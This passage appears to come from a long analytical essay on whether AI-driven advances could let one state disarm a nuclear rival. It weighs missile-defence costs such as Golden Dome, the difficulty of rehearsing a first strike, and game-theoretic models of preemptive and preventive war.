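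This would only have to stop the few dozen missiles left after a first strike, and Pimpale doesn't claim that it would stop an intact Russian arsenal. Today's American system could not stop even those few dozen. It has 44 interceptors, each with about a 55 per cent chance of success. Firing four at each warhead would raise the chance to about 96 per cent if their failures were independent, but would use up all 44 on 11 warheads, and one fully loaded submarine could carry 80 or more.

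The accounts Pimpale cites don't quite support a tenfold saving. If AI did all the research and administration for nothing, the two firms' costs would fall by 49 to 69 per cent, making them two or three times cheaper. To become ten times cheaper, they would also have to cut their production costs, which include welding, assembly and bought-in parts, by two-thirds to four-fifths. Pimpale can fairly reply that suppliers' prices would fall too, and that military contracts involve more paperwork than commercial ones. But he also says his forecast doesn't depend on progress in robotics, which makes cuts of that size harder to believe.

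### What would a shield in space cost?

The United States is already planning a shield of roughly this kind, called Golden Dome, which President Trump ordered in January 2025. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated in May 2026 that a system matching his order would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. According to The War Zone's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*, CBO assumed 7,800 interceptors in orbit at about $22 million each, enough to attack just ten missiles at once. Air resistance would bring each one down after about five years, so the United States would have to launch nearly 1,600 replacements a year.

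So many are necessary because satellites in low orbit keep moving, and at any moment most of them are over the wrong part of the world. CBO's design needs 780 interceptors in orbit to have two within reach of one missile. A Russian missile submarine carries 16 missiles, so stopping them all at once would take about 12,500 interceptors. A Soviet submarine fired 16 missiles in under four minutes in a 1991 exercise. Pimpale thinks a submarine fires more slowly, at about one missile a minute, which would give new interceptors time to move into range.

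Pimpale's 100,000 interceptors would be ample if he is right about the price. The table compares his estimate with CBO's, before and after applying the tenfold saving he expects from AI to CBO's price.

| | Pimpale | CBO's price | CBO's price cut tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| One interceptor | $200,000 | $22 million | $2.2 million |
| 100,000 interceptors | $20 billion | $2.2 trillion | $220 billion |
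| Replacing a fifth each year | $4 billion | $440 billion | $44 billion |
| Stopping one more missile fired from the same place | $156 million | $17 billion | $1.7 billion |

Pimpale starts from a 1988 official estimate for Brilliant Pebbles, a similar American scheme, which is roughly $1 million per interceptor in today's money. No factory ever mass-produced them. *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Stein, Lewis and Lair, 2026) reports that two of the scheme's supporters proposed a trial in 1990 that would have cost $10 million per interceptor. Cheaper rockets would not close the gap either, because CBO already assumed cheap launches, which account for less than 5 per cent of the cost of its space layer.

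Pimpale's $20 billion figure is very hard to believe, but going by the last column, a superpower might still be able to afford the system if AI really made it ten times cheaper. A country that spends over $800 billion a year on defence could find $220 billion over several years if it thought the shield would let it win a nuclear war.

Showing that interceptors would become cheaper than missiles is harder. If Norland's first strike destroys 95 per cent of Westmark's missiles, Westmark has to build 20 for each one that survives. Norland then spends less than Westmark if a missile costs more than about $8 million at Pimpale's price, $86 million at a tenth of CBO's price, or $860 million at CBO's full price. Intercontinental missiles generally cost tens of millions of dollars, so Norland would spend far less than Westmark at Pimpale's price, probably slightly more at a tenth of CBO's price, and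 far more at CBO's full price. Westmark could do better by spending the money on submarines, which are more likely to survive.

It could also build missiles whose engines burn out sooner. Stein and colleagues estimate how far an interceptor can travel before that happens. If it flies at speed v, the missile's engines burn for T seconds, and the defender needs t seconds to detect the launch and release the interceptor, its reach is:

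R = v(T − t)

The table uses an interceptor speed of four kilometres a second, the one that Stein and colleagues consider most feasible.

| Missile | Burn time | Reach after a 45-second delay | Reach after a 15-second delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| SS-18, in silos | About 250 seconds | 820 km | 940 km |
| SS-25, on trucks | 186 seconds | 564 km | 684 km |
| Possible fast-burning missile | 100 seconds | 220 km | 340 km |

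The number of interceptors needed is roughly proportional to the inverse square of each one's reach. With a 45-second delay, the defender would therefore need between six and seven times as many against the fast-burning missile as against the SS-25. AI could help by shortening the delay. Cutting it to 15 seconds would reduce the number needed against the SS-25 by about a third. But that would leave people practically no time to decide, and Stein and colleagues warn that such a system might attack a peaceful space launch.

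The Pentagon rejects the trillion-dollar estimates. General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, puts its cost at $185 billion over ten years. NPR's *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026) reports that he told Congress outside critics take the price of an old system and multiply it. He may have a point. MeriTalk's *Sen King* reports that David Mosher, CBO's head of national security analysis, said at a hearing that CBO did not cost Guetlein's design. But the Pentagon has refused to brief CBO, so outsiders can't check Guetlein's figure. Another independent estimate, by Todd Harrison of the American Enterprise Institute, runs from $250 billion to $2.4 trillion, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says*.

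Guetlein has also said that he won't put the interceptors meant to hit missiles while their engines are burning into production if they prove unaffordable. Leaving all space-based interceptors out of CBO's system would cut its cost to $448 billion, Defense One (2026) reports. In September, Guetlein said Golden Dome would prioritize stopping decapitation strikes and attacks by "rogue" states. CBO thinks that even its own, more expensive system could not fully counter a large Russian or Chinese attack. But neither Guetlein nor CBO was considering whether a shield could stop the missiles that survived a first strike.

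### Construction time and other ways to deliver a bomb

Pimpale allows three to five years to build the defences. Golden Dome is on a slower schedule. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) gives 2028 for a first stage, made mostly from existing equipment, and 2035 for a second stage that depends on new technology. Flight tests of the space interceptors are due to begin in 2027. AI might speed up the design work, but much of the schedule would still depend on rocket launches and production lines.

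A state can't hide tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit, so its rival would see the shield being built. Pimpale puts the present American lead over China in AI at about seven months. If that lead stayed the same, China would have AI as good as the AI that designed the shield about seven months into a four-year construction programme. It could then spend the remaining three years or more making its own missiles cheaper. Pimpale expects the lead to grow because better AI helps to build better AI, and his argument depends on that growth.

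The online essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* accepts that AI may soon advance military research by decades, but concludes that the United States probably couldn't overcome China's deterrent. China could use its own AI industry to rebuild its ability to retaliate. The essay's conclusion is more tentative for Russia, which has little AI of its own. The essay also accepts Pimpale's point that a strike and a shield might succeed together where each would fail alone.

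A shield against missiles would not stop every nuclear weapon. Winter-Levy mentions Poseidon, a nuclear-powered Russian torpedo that could travel thousands of miles to a port, and bombs that agents could smuggle into the attacker's country before a war. He compares the smuggled bombs to the weapons Ukraine smuggled deep into Russia and used to attack airfields. Pimpale dismisses Poseidon because nobody outside Russia has verified its performance, it can attack only the coast, and sensors good enough to find submarines should find it too. He is probably right that it would be a poor substitute for missiles. Smuggled bombs are harder to dismiss, because neither satellites nor interceptors would help much against them. But they would be a very bad way to keep the peace, because a customs officer might find one in peacetime.

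Pimpale also doubts that a state could deter a distant attacker by threatening to explode bombs on its own territory and spread fallout, a variant of the threat that Goldstein and Salib describe. Most fallout lands fairly close to the explosion, so the state would mainly poison itself and its neighbours.

### An attack nobody can rehearse

Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, make a simpler objection. Norland can test a missile or a tracking program, but it can't practise destroying all of Westmark's forces at once. Testing its malicious software on Westmark's real command network might look like the start of the war. Lalwani asks listeners to imagine telling the president that an AI system has located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president would have to believe it, and then risk the country on it by launching hundreds or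 thousands of warheads.

Statistics support them. To be 95 per cent confident that a method fails less than once in 100 attempts, Norland would need about 300 realistic tests with no failures. To show that it fails less than once in 1,000, it would need about 3,000. Norland might manage that many computer trials of its tracking software, but hardly that many missile launches. It will also never have carried out the whole plan before the real strike, so a flaw that affects the whole plan might not show up until then.

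Norland could rehearse more than this suggests. Every day, it could predict where each of Westmark's submarines was, then check the predictions when the submarines returned to port. A year of correct predictions would be strong evidence that Norland could locate the submarines, but only on peacetime patrols.

Better simulation is a possible answer. AI could run millions of simulated attacks with different weather, equipment failures and enemy reactions, which would expose many mistakes in the plan. But the simulations depend on what Norland knows about Westmark. If Norland doesn't know about a backup radio link, every simulation will omit it and wrongly predict success.

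A very large lead would be a better answer, because Norland wouldn't need precise estimates if it had a wide margin for error. Suppose it had three ways of destroying each target, each with a 90 per cent chance of success. If they were independent, the chance that all three failed would be one in 1,000. Or suppose it expected 15 warheads to survive and had built a shield that could stop 300. Its strike could then go very badly wrong without Norland losing a city. The drones and robot factories that Leopold Aschenbrenner describes would provide such a margin if anyone could build them.

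But a shield that could stop all 300 warheads would put Norland in the position described in claim C. Norland would have the least need to strike first when its lead made striking safest.

A sudden advance in intelligence analysis is a more awkward case. Winter-Levy points out that a state could use AI to find new information in data it already holds, and its rivals might not notice. Norland might then know for a few months where the weapons were, without a shield or any other margin. Winter-Levy and Lalwani think governments should take very rapid progress in AI seriously even if it is unlikely. But they expect armies to take much longer to trust and adopt a new system than engineers take to build it, especially when a mistake could destroy the country.

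### What would victory mean?

A successful strike could still kill millions of people. Pimpale cites a 1986 study that estimated an attack on American missile silos would kill 100,000 to 200,000 people in the explosions and 2.2 million to 14.9 million through fallout. Strikes on bomber bases, which are often nearer cities, would immediately kill another 4.2 million to 6.7 million. Fallout from an American attack on China could also contaminate South Korea and Japan, which are American allies.

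Pimpale expects more accurate missiles to change this. A warhead that lands very close to a silo can be much smaller, and he thinks the death toll might fall to tens of thousands. That is plausible for silos, which don't move, but an attacker would need large warheads, or many of them, to destroy a truck that could be anywhere in an area of 100 square kilometres.

Scientists disagree about the effect on the climate. Burning cities produce soot, and if enough of it rises into the stratosphere, above the rain that would wash it out, it can block sunlight for years, causing a nuclear winter. In *Global food insecurity and famine* (2022), Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues estimated that a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people, mostly through hunger, and that a war between India and Pakistan could kill more than two billion.

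In 2018, by contrast, Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, simulated the fires from a smaller war with 100 small weapons and found that too little soot would reach the stratosphere to cause serious cooling. Robock and two colleagues replied that the simulated district contained too little flammable material and that the simulation ended too soon. A team at Livermore, another weapons laboratory, later found that the result depended heavily on how much fuel a city contained. In 2025 the US National Academies reported large uncertainties at each stage, from the fires to the effects on people. A United Nations scientific panel is due to report in 2027.

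The dispute matters less for a strike on remote silos alone, which would burn far less than an attack on cities. But some naval ports, air bases and command posts are in or near cities, and the surviving enemy missiles would probably be aimed at cities too. In 2012 Robock and Owen Toon argued that soot from a large attack could starve the attacker's own people even if nobody fired back, which they called "self-assured destruction". Norland would have to bet that they were wrong, and no existing evidence justifies much confidence that they were.

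Britain and France have a treaty commitment to help defend the United States, so if China attacked the United States, it might have to disarm all three. If it had a 95 per cent chance of disarming each, and the results were independent, its chance of disarming all three would be 86 per cent. Pimpale calls it extremely unclear whether Britain and France would join such a war, but China would have to decide whether to attack them before it fired.

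An American attack on Russia would leave China untouched. The United States would use about 850 to 1,240 of its deployed warheads on Russian silos and dispersed launchers before attacking any submarines or airfields, assuming two warheads for each silo and Geist and Lohn's figures for the launchers. It would then face a frightened China with several hundred warheads and strong reason to put them on alert.

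Finally, a disarmed enemy would not have to obey. Pimpale expects the victim to surrender, because the attacker could use its remaining weapons to threaten the victim's cities. The threat might work, but the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in 1948, when only the United States had nuclear weapons. Winter-Levy also points to Vietnam and Afghanistan, where the United States lost despite years of overwhelming technical superiority. Even if Norland destroyed every missile in Westmark, it might have to occupy the country to make it obey.

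## Can both sides believe that whoever strikes first wins?

Norland and Westmark can both believe claim A, that whoever strikes first wins, without contradicting each other. Each expects to win if it strikes first and to lose if the other does. Nobody can guarantee that a disarming strike would succeed, but governments act on what they believe, so even a false belief can start a war.

They can also agree on claim B, that only the AI leader can win by striking first, as long as they agree on who leads. They will draw different conclusions from it, since it gives Norland an opportunity and Westmark a problem. If both governments believe claim C, that their own side wins whoever starts, at least one of them is wrong. Political scientists call this situation mutual optimism.

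| Shared belief | Can both be right? | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| A: whoever strikes first wins | Yes | Each strikes for fear of being second |
| B, and both think Norland leads | Yes | Norland strikes before its lead shrinks, or Westmark acts before the lead grows |
| B, but each thinks that it leads | No | Each thinks that it alone could strike successfully |
| C: our side wins whoever starts | No | Neither will compromise |

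### How much fear would justify a strike?

Suppose Norland believes claim A but would still prefer peace to a successful war. Give peace a value of zero. Striking first costs Norland s, which includes any retaliation and fallout, and being struck first costs it d. If Norland thinks that Westmark will strike with probability q, waiting has an expected cost of q × d, while striking costs s for certain. Striking pays if:

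q > s/d

*The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (Ellsberg, 1960) calls this threshold the "critical risk".

Let d be 100. If Norland would still lose 20 by striking first, because some of Westmark's missiles would get through, it should strike only if it puts the chance of a Westmark attack above 20 per cent. If AI helps to cut that loss to 2, any chance above 2 per cent is enough. Westmark may be no more hostile than before, but in a serious crisis a government could easily put the chance above 2 per cent.

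If Norland would gain from a successful strike, s is negative. A war that left Norland 5 better off than peace would be worth starting even if q were zero. Norland would then have a reason to strike even if it didn't fear an attack, so Westmark couldn't protect itself by proving that it has no plans to attack.

Norland's expected loss from striking, s, has to include the chance that the strike fails. Suppose its plan has a 90 per cent chance of working, in which case Norland loses 2, and a 10 per cent chance of failing, in which case it loses 100. Then s is 11.8, and the threshold is about 12 per cent rather than 2. The threshold would fall to 3 per cent only if Norland believed that its untested plan had about a 1 per cent chance of failing.

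A crisis can lower the threshold without any change in weapons. If Norland is losing a conventional war over the strait, and expects to end up 10 worse off even if nobody uses nuclear weapons, waiting becomes less attractive. With s at 20 and d at 100, the threshold falls from 20 to 11 per cent.

One side's weapons also affect the other side's threshold for striking first. Ellsberg's example was a proposal to put slow, unprotected American missiles in Europe. The Soviet Union could easily have destroyed them on the ground, so they would have done little to deter a Soviet strike. But they would have made an American first strike more damaging, so Moscow would have had more to lose by waiting and more reason to expect an attack. Armed drones that Norland kept near Westmark's missile launchers might have the same effect. If they raised Westmark's loss from being struck from 100 to 125, and its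 loss from striking first stayed at 20, its threshold would fall from 20 to 16 per cent.

Trinkunas and Lin (2026), in *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, describe two ways newer weapons could make this worse. First, an attacker that damaged nuclear forces with conventional weapons or cyberattacks might expect the victim to hesitate before replying with nuclear weapons, which would lower s. Second, many satellites and communications networks serve both conventional and nuclear forces. If Norland attacked one to win a conventional battle, Westmark might conclude that a nuclear strike was coming, which would raise q.

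It is hard to imagine a president starting a nuclear war over a 3 per cent chance of being attacked. Ninety-seven times in 100, she would have killed huge numbers of people to prevent an attack that was never coming. This suggests that most leaders' real s is well above the figure a planner would get by counting the missiles likely to land. Ellsberg himself described his framework as "at most" a tool for raising useful questions.

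### Can fear feed on itself?

Norland's estimate of q depends partly on what it thinks Westmark fears. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether two rational opponents could reason their way into a war like this. The paper, later a chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling 1980), begins with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would like the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may shoot because he thinks the householder is about to, and the householder may shoot because he has guessed what the burglar is thinking.

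Schelling's analysis of rational players is more reassuring than the story. He gave each side a known chance of attacking when it shouldn't, through madness, error or a secret preference for war. Peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, suffering one −0.5, and a simultaneous attack 0. With these payoffs, both sides keep the peace as long as each one's chance of attacking when it shouldn't is below 50 per cent. Their worries about each other's worries don't make a strike more likely, because both can see that the basic risk doesn't justify one.

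More generally, if a side gains h from a successful surprise strike and loses h from suffering one, the highest risk it can tolerate is 1 − h. An improvement in AI that raised h to 0.98 would cut that limit from 50 to 2 per cent. Above the limit, both sides strike, even if only one is too erratic. If that side is Westmark, Norland strikes to protect itself, and Westmark, expecting this, strikes too.

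A true spiral needs a further cause, which Schelling found in imperfect warning systems. A government that is more worried about a surprise attack will demand less evidence before it fires, which makes it more likely to fire at a false alarm. Its rival sees this and does the same. Suppose each side starts with a 1 per cent chance of attacking by mistake, and adds 0.8 percentage points for every point it sees in the other's chance. Both chances settle at 5 per cent. If each side would deliberately strike first only when the other's chance of attacking exceeded 20 per cent, neither would strike. If that threshold were 2 per cent, both would have tolerated the original risk, but not the 5 per cent risk their precautions created. If each side added a full point or more for every point it saw, the chances would keep rising.

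Schelling concluded that if both sides were equally likely to attack without provocation and could agree only on identical warning systems, they would do best to have none, provided that peace was worth more than victory. But neither side could check whether the other was keeping a less drastic agreement. Westmark can count Norland's radars, but it can't see how much evidence Norland's officers have orders to wait for. It would be harder still to see how cautiously Norland had set its warning software.

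The problem is worse when a government expects repeated crises. If Norland expects ten more, each with a 1 per cent chance that Westmark attacks, the chance of at least one attack is almost 10 per cent. A government with a 2 per cent threshold could wait through any one of those crises but might not be willing to face all ten. Schelling found that in such a sequence, if the total risk is too high, whoever has the first turn attacks at once.

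Schelling also showed that a state can gain by weakening its own ability to surprise its rival. Suppose victory is worth twice as much as peace, and each side has a one-in-five chance of attacking without good reason. Peace holds only if a surprise attack by either side would succeed less than 40 per cent of the time. If Norland's attack would succeed more often than that, Norland should want to visibly reduce its chances of success, or even pay to improve Westmark's warning system. Schelling compared this to two distrustful business partners who put separate padlocks on their vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him, because otherwise they can't do business.

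In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon is sceptical that this kind of fear could cause a war by itself. He thinks two states that would both rather leave each other alone should be able to avoid war by talking. This is persuasive if each side only needs to hear the other's plans, but less so if an officer has ten minutes to decide after an alert from a warning system, or if either side would gain by lying.

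### What would a peaceful deal have to offer?

Fearon was more interested in disputes in which neither state could trust the other to keep a deal. He imagined two gunslingers who both prefer peace to a gunfight, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can believe the other's promise not to shoot. The usual advice for building trust is to cooperate for as long as the other side does, but this is useless when the first betrayal may be fatal.

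He turned this into a test of whether a peaceful deal can hold. Let the thing in dispute be worth 1, and let x be Norland's share under a deal. Norland wins a war with probability F if it strikes first and S if it strikes second. Starting a war costs Norland N and costs Westmark W, measured as shares of the stake. Norland will keep the deal if it gets at least what it expects from attacking:

x ≥ F − N

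Westmark would win with probability 1 − S if it attacked, so it will keep the deal if:

1 − x ≥ 1 − S − W, which means x ≤ S + W

Some value of x satisfies both governments only if:

F − S ≤ N + W

A peaceful deal is possible only if the first-strike advantage in the probability of winning is no greater than the sum of each side's costs when it strikes. Suppose Norland and Westmark are rivals, Norland has a 70 per cent chance of winning if it strikes first and 40 per cent if it strikes second, and war costs each side 20 per cent of the stake. Any deal that gives Norland between 50 and 60 per cent of the stake will hold. If Norland's chances are instead 90 and 20 per cent, it needs at least 70 per cent of the stake to keep the peace and Westmark needs at least 60, so no division can satisfy both.

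If claim A is true, F is 1 and S is zero, so peace requires the two sides' costs to add up to at least the whole stake. If their costs are equal, each must expect to lose the equivalent of half the stake even if its strike succeeds. In a dispute about a strait, the loss of one city would easily be enough. But a government that had disarmed its rival could demand far more than a strait, which makes the stake larger and the condition harder to meet. Both sides can therefore believe that whoever strikes first wins and still remain at peace, if they also believe that winning would be ruinous. The danger is much greater if both expect to win with few losses.

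Fearon distinguishes this kind of advantage from two others that people also call offensive. New technology might make attacking cheaper without improving the attacker's chance of winning. That leaves fewer deals both sides would accept, but doesn't stop them from trusting a deal. Or it might make total victory and total defeat both more likely, and stalemate less likely. This could discourage war, because states that care mainly about survival don't want to gamble with it. A strike plan that would probably destroy every target, but might miss half of them because of one hidden flaw, is such a gamble.

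He also doubts that first-strike advantages are often large enough to rule out every deal. European leaders in 1914 held extreme views about the value of attacking first, yet they had been living at peace with the same weapons. He thinks these advantages usually make war more likely by leaving less room for compromise, so that a bluff or a misunderstanding can more easily start one. The 1914 example is less reassuring for AI, because a government might gain the ability to find submarines in a few months and have no experience of keeping the peace with it.

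### Why the belief may defeat itself

If Westmark believes claim A, it has a strong reason to make the claim false. It can hide more of its forces and try to fool the sensors looking for them. Trinkunas and Lin agree with Geist that deception might leave an attacker too unsure to strike, although the contributors to the collection Trinkunas and Lin introduce are generally pessimistic. If these measures raised the loss Norland would suffer by striking from 2 to 60, the threshold would rise from 2 to 60 per cent.

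Other responses are less welcome. Trinkunas and Lin expect that threatened states may launch on warning, let field commanders use nuclear weapons, or put more emphasis on striking first themselves. The table shows the likely effects of each response if Westmark chose it and Norland knew.

| Westmark's response | Norland's threshold for striking | Risk of war by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Hide submarines and launchers | Rises | Rises for a time if hiding them looks like preparation to attack |
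| Launch on warning | Rises | Rises because of false alarms |
| Let commanders fire | Rises | Rises because more people can make a mistake |
| Prepare to strike first | Falls, because being struck would be worse | Rises |

Launch on warning could therefore make a calculated first strike pointless and still increase the chance of nuclear war. Suppose it lifts Norland's threshold from 2 to 60 per cent but raises the chance of an accidental launch from 1 to 3 per cent in each crisis. Norland no longer has a reason to strike, but an accidental war is three times as likely. Trinkunas and Lin suggest avoiding this risk by relying on submarines and aircraft instead of missiles in fixed silos.

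If Westmark needs three days to hide its launchers, Norland has three days in which it could still strike and suffer little in return. Norland may have had no intention of attacking until it saw that this chance would soon be gone. Westmark would do better to keep many of its forces hidden all the time, even though this is expensive, than to start hiding them during a crisis.

Two well-informed governments are therefore unlikely to keep believing claim A for long if cheap countermeasures exist. The belief could last if the only remedy were a new class of submarine that took 15 years to build. It could also last if one side had a capability that the other didn't know about, although then they would no longer share the belief.

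### Secrets and bluffs

Suppose Norland's software discovers that a pump on Westmark's submarines makes a faint but recognisable sound. Norland could show Westmark a map of where the submarines were last week and demand concessions. Westmark might give way, but it would also change its patrol routes and look for the fault, so Norland has to hide the discovery if it wants to keep the ability to strike.

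Fearon argues that a state may get a better deal by proving how strong it is, but explaining how it would win a war can make victory less likely, especially if the plan depends on striking first. He gives the example of the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Before the war, Russia was almost certain it would win, while Japan's chief of staff put his own side's chances at even.

Norland's silence may make war more likely. Westmark believes its submarines are safe, so it sees no reason to compromise over the strait or fix the pump. Norland knows it could win and can't understand why Westmark is so stubborn. Both would have been safer if Westmark had known about the weakness, at least once it had had time to fix the pump.

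States also have reasons to exaggerate their abilities. Norland might hint that it can find submarines when it can't, hoping that Westmark will back down. If Westmark believes the hint, it may adopt launch on warning in response to a threat that doesn't exist. Both problems are worse for analytical software than for a shield in orbit, because software is hard for an outsider to judge and demonstrating it may reveal how it works.

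The same uncertainty affects claim B. Public tests may show which country has the best commercial AI model, but not which has the best software for tracking submarines, or whether that country's armed forces know how to use it. So each government could sincerely think it leads.

### When both expect to win

Two rivals can both be optimistic about winning a war and still reach a deal. Suppose Norland and Westmark each think they have a 60 per cent chance of winning, and fighting would bring each of them losses worth 15 per cent of the stake. Each would accept 45 per cent of the stake, so both would prefer an equal split to war. But if each puts its chance of winning at 90 per cent, each will want at least 75 per cent, and no split can satisfy both.

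Some theorists doubt that rational governments would go to war for this reason. In *Mutual Optimism and War*, Fey and Ramsay (2007) proved that they would not, under three conditions: both sides know that war is wasteful, war happens only if both prefer it to a settlement, and both can see that it is about to happen. Each government should then learn something from the other's willingness to fight.

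In a simple game, two governments secretly test their forces and each gets a score from 1 to 10. The higher score wins a war, but if either government refuses to fight, they share the stake equally. Even a government with an above-average score, such as 6, has reason to refuse, because its rival will agree to fight only if it has a good score too. If governments with scores below 6 always refuse, a government with a 6 can at best tie, so it should also refuse. The same reasoning applies to a 7, an 8 and a 9. Two governments with a 10 would also do better to share the stake and avoid the losses from fighting.

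Critics replied that the proof only works if one state can impose peace on another that strictly prefers war. They found that if either side can start a war alone, enough optimism can cause one. They accepted the mathematics but thought the proof had little to do with real crises.

The critics' objection is especially strong for a surprise attack. Norland doesn't need Westmark's consent and makes sure Westmark doesn't see the war coming, so two of the three conditions fail. In the game, a 6 gives Norland a 55 per cent chance of winning against a rival with an unknown score, if each side is equally likely to win a tie. Westmark's agreement to fight would show that its score is probably high, but Norland can attack without waiting for it to agree. An advantage from striking first would make the attack even more tempting.

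In *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight*, Fey and Ramsay (2011) later examined models in which either side can choose war. In these models, war can happen without mutual optimism, and mutual optimism does not always lead to war. These results are a good reason not to blame every war on overconfidence, but they give a government little reassurance about a rival that is confident and able to strike by surprise.

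There is also little evidence that leaders reason as carefully as the players in the 2007 proof. Fearon wrote that he knew of no clear case in which leaders lowered their estimate of their own military chances because an opponent refused to back down. They often decided that the opponent was more determined than they had thought, but not that it was stronger. Trinkunas and Lin add that leaders under pressure tend to overestimate their abilities, and that early enthusiasm for a new technology could make this worse. A Norland president who believed claim C might mistake Westmark's firmness for stupidity, when Westmark was standing firm because it had found a way to hide its missiles.

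### When only the AI leader can win

Under claim B, the governments may agree completely about who is stronger and still fight. Fearon explains preventive war this way. Even if the weaker side doesn't expect an attack, it may go to war because it fears the terms it will have to accept once its rival has become stronger.

Suppose control of the strait is worth 1 a year, and Westmark values each year at 90 per cent of the one before, so controlling it for ever is worth 10. At present neither side can disarm the other, and Westmark has an even chance of winning a conventional war, so fighting now is worth 5 minus the harm the war does to Westmark. From next year, Norland's AI will let it take everything. The most Norland can give Westmark now is this year's entire benefit, worth 1. Westmark will therefore fight if the war does it less than 4 in harm.

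Norland would gladly promise Westmark a permanent share of the strait to prevent the war, but Westmark can't rely on the promise because nothing will make Norland keep it next year. Neither government has misunderstood the other, and better intelligence about Norland's intentions would not help much, since those intentions could change as its power does.

Whether the two sides can avoid war depends heavily on how fast power shifts. If Norland's chance of winning a war rose only from 50 to 55 per cent and then stayed there, Norland could keep the peace by letting Westmark have the full benefit this year, even if Westmark would lose nothing by going to war. Westmark would get 1 now and about 4 from its later share, for a total slightly above the 5 it could expect from fighting. Powell (2006) traces preventive wars, wars over first-strike advantages and wars over strategic territory to the same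 cause, a large, rapid shift in power that the two sides can't bargain away. Slow progress in AI would give Norland and Westmark repeated chances to adjust their bargain, while a sudden leap might leave Westmark with only one chance to act.

Westmark needs only to believe that the leap is coming. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, list preventive war among the catastrophic risks of a race to build AGI. They think it especially plausible if rivals cannot credibly promise not to use AGI to dominate one another. The online essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* also argues that there is a significant risk of war before one state develops superintelligence, and attributes that risk more to this commitment problem than to secrecy about capabilities.

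But nuclear weapons should make Westmark more careful. If an open attack might bring nuclear retaliation, the expected loss could be far above 4, and Westmark would look for something less drastic. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that great powers will sabotage a rival's attempt to build superintelligence alone, with cyberattacks or even strikes on its data centres, and that this threat could restrain everyone. The paper calls this arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction. An IAPS analysis breaks the argument into three steps: China expects an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, China's sabotage delays the project by at least six months, and the United States backs down instead of risking a world war. It gives these steps chances of about 70, 60 and 60 per cent, or roughly 25 per cent for all three. These are one researcher's guesses,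 but they point to an obvious weakness, which is that AI progress is gradual, so neither side may know which advance will provoke an attack.

A state with a growing lead has its own reason to slow down, because limiting its future strength may prevent an attack now. Fearon notes that European powers sometimes acted on this reasoning by letting their rivals take compensating territory. Norland might offer to delay its most threatening military systems or share some of its AI with Westmark. IAPS also mentions building into the leader's AI models a rule against helping to overthrow foreign governments and an instruction to block any new model that lacks the rule. But Westmark would have to inspect the models to know that the rule was there, and Norland might fear that the inspectors would learn enough for Westmark to catch up.

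## Have rivals shared such a belief before?

Rival governments have often worried about who would strike first, but they have rarely both accepted claim A, that whoever strikes first wins. More often, each side believed a different part of it, or only one side believed it.

| | What each side believed | Was it true? | What each side did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1914 | France and Russia feared being a few days late. Germany feared Russia's growth. | Defenders had the advantage, though Russia was growing | Russia and France began mobilising in secret. Germany attacked. |
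| 1950s | American and Soviet officers both thought the first blow might be decisive | Probably close to true for the United States, not for the Soviet Union | Both planned to preempt. Neither struck. |
| 1967 | Israel and Egypt both knew that striking first would help. Egypt underestimated how much. | True of their air forces | Israel struck. Egypt waited. |
| 1983 | Moscow feared decapitation. Washington did not expect to disarm Moscow. | A disarming strike was out of reach | Soviet spies looked for signs of an attack |
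| 2006 | Two American scholars thought the United States could disarm Russia. Washington denied it. | Untested | Russia and China kept modernising |

### The cult of the offensive

Political scientists took many of their ideas about first-strike advantages from the outbreak of the First World War. In *The Cult of the Offensive*, Van Evera (1984) argued that European armies had persuaded themselves that attackers held the advantage, although machine guns, barbed wire and railways helped defenders. He described how the French general Ferdinand Foch used arithmetic to conclude that faster guns favour the attack. If 2,000 men attack 1,000 and everybody fires once a minute, the attackers fire 1,000 more bullets a minute than the defenders. If everybody fires ten times a minute, they fire 10,000 more.

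The attackers fire twice as many bullets as the defenders at both rates of fire, but men crossing open ground are much easier to hit than men in a trench. Suppose one defender's bullet in 100 hits somebody, but only one attacker's bullet in 1,000 does. At the slower rate, the attackers lose ten men a minute and the defenders lose two. At the faster rate, they lose 100 and 20, so the attack collapses sooner. People could easily make the same mistake about AI, since speeding up both sides need not help the attacker.

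Jack Snyder argued in *The Ideology of the Offensive* (1984) that armies' own interests and habits of mind led planners to prefer attack even when their governments mainly wanted to be safe. An army that plans to attack can choose where to fight and has a good argument for a bigger budget.

If attack is that powerful, even a short delay looks fatal. On 29 July 1914 the French commander, Joseph Joffre, warned the cabinet that once Germany began preparing, France would lose ten to twelve miles of territory for each day it delayed calling up reservists. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, feared that Germany could mobilise in secret and apparently thought Russia could too. Russia ordered full mobilisation on the evening of 30 July, but the next morning the German ambassador brought one of the red posters announcing it to Sazonov's ministry.

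Van Evera estimated that mobilising first could have given a state a lead of two to four days at most, because rivals usually detected secret preparations within 6 to 18 hours and decided what to do in a day or two. At Joffre's rate of ground lost per day of delay, France would have lost between 20 and 48 miles. German armies soon advanced much further than that and still failed to win.

Germany did have one pressing reason to move early: its armies had to pass through the Belgian rail junction of Liège and capture the tunnels and bridges there before Belgium could organise a defence. German mobilisation therefore led almost directly to an attack. Van Evera concluded that the war was "in some modest measure preemptive", because Russia and France mobilised partly for fear of being late, and their mobilisations helped set off the German plan.

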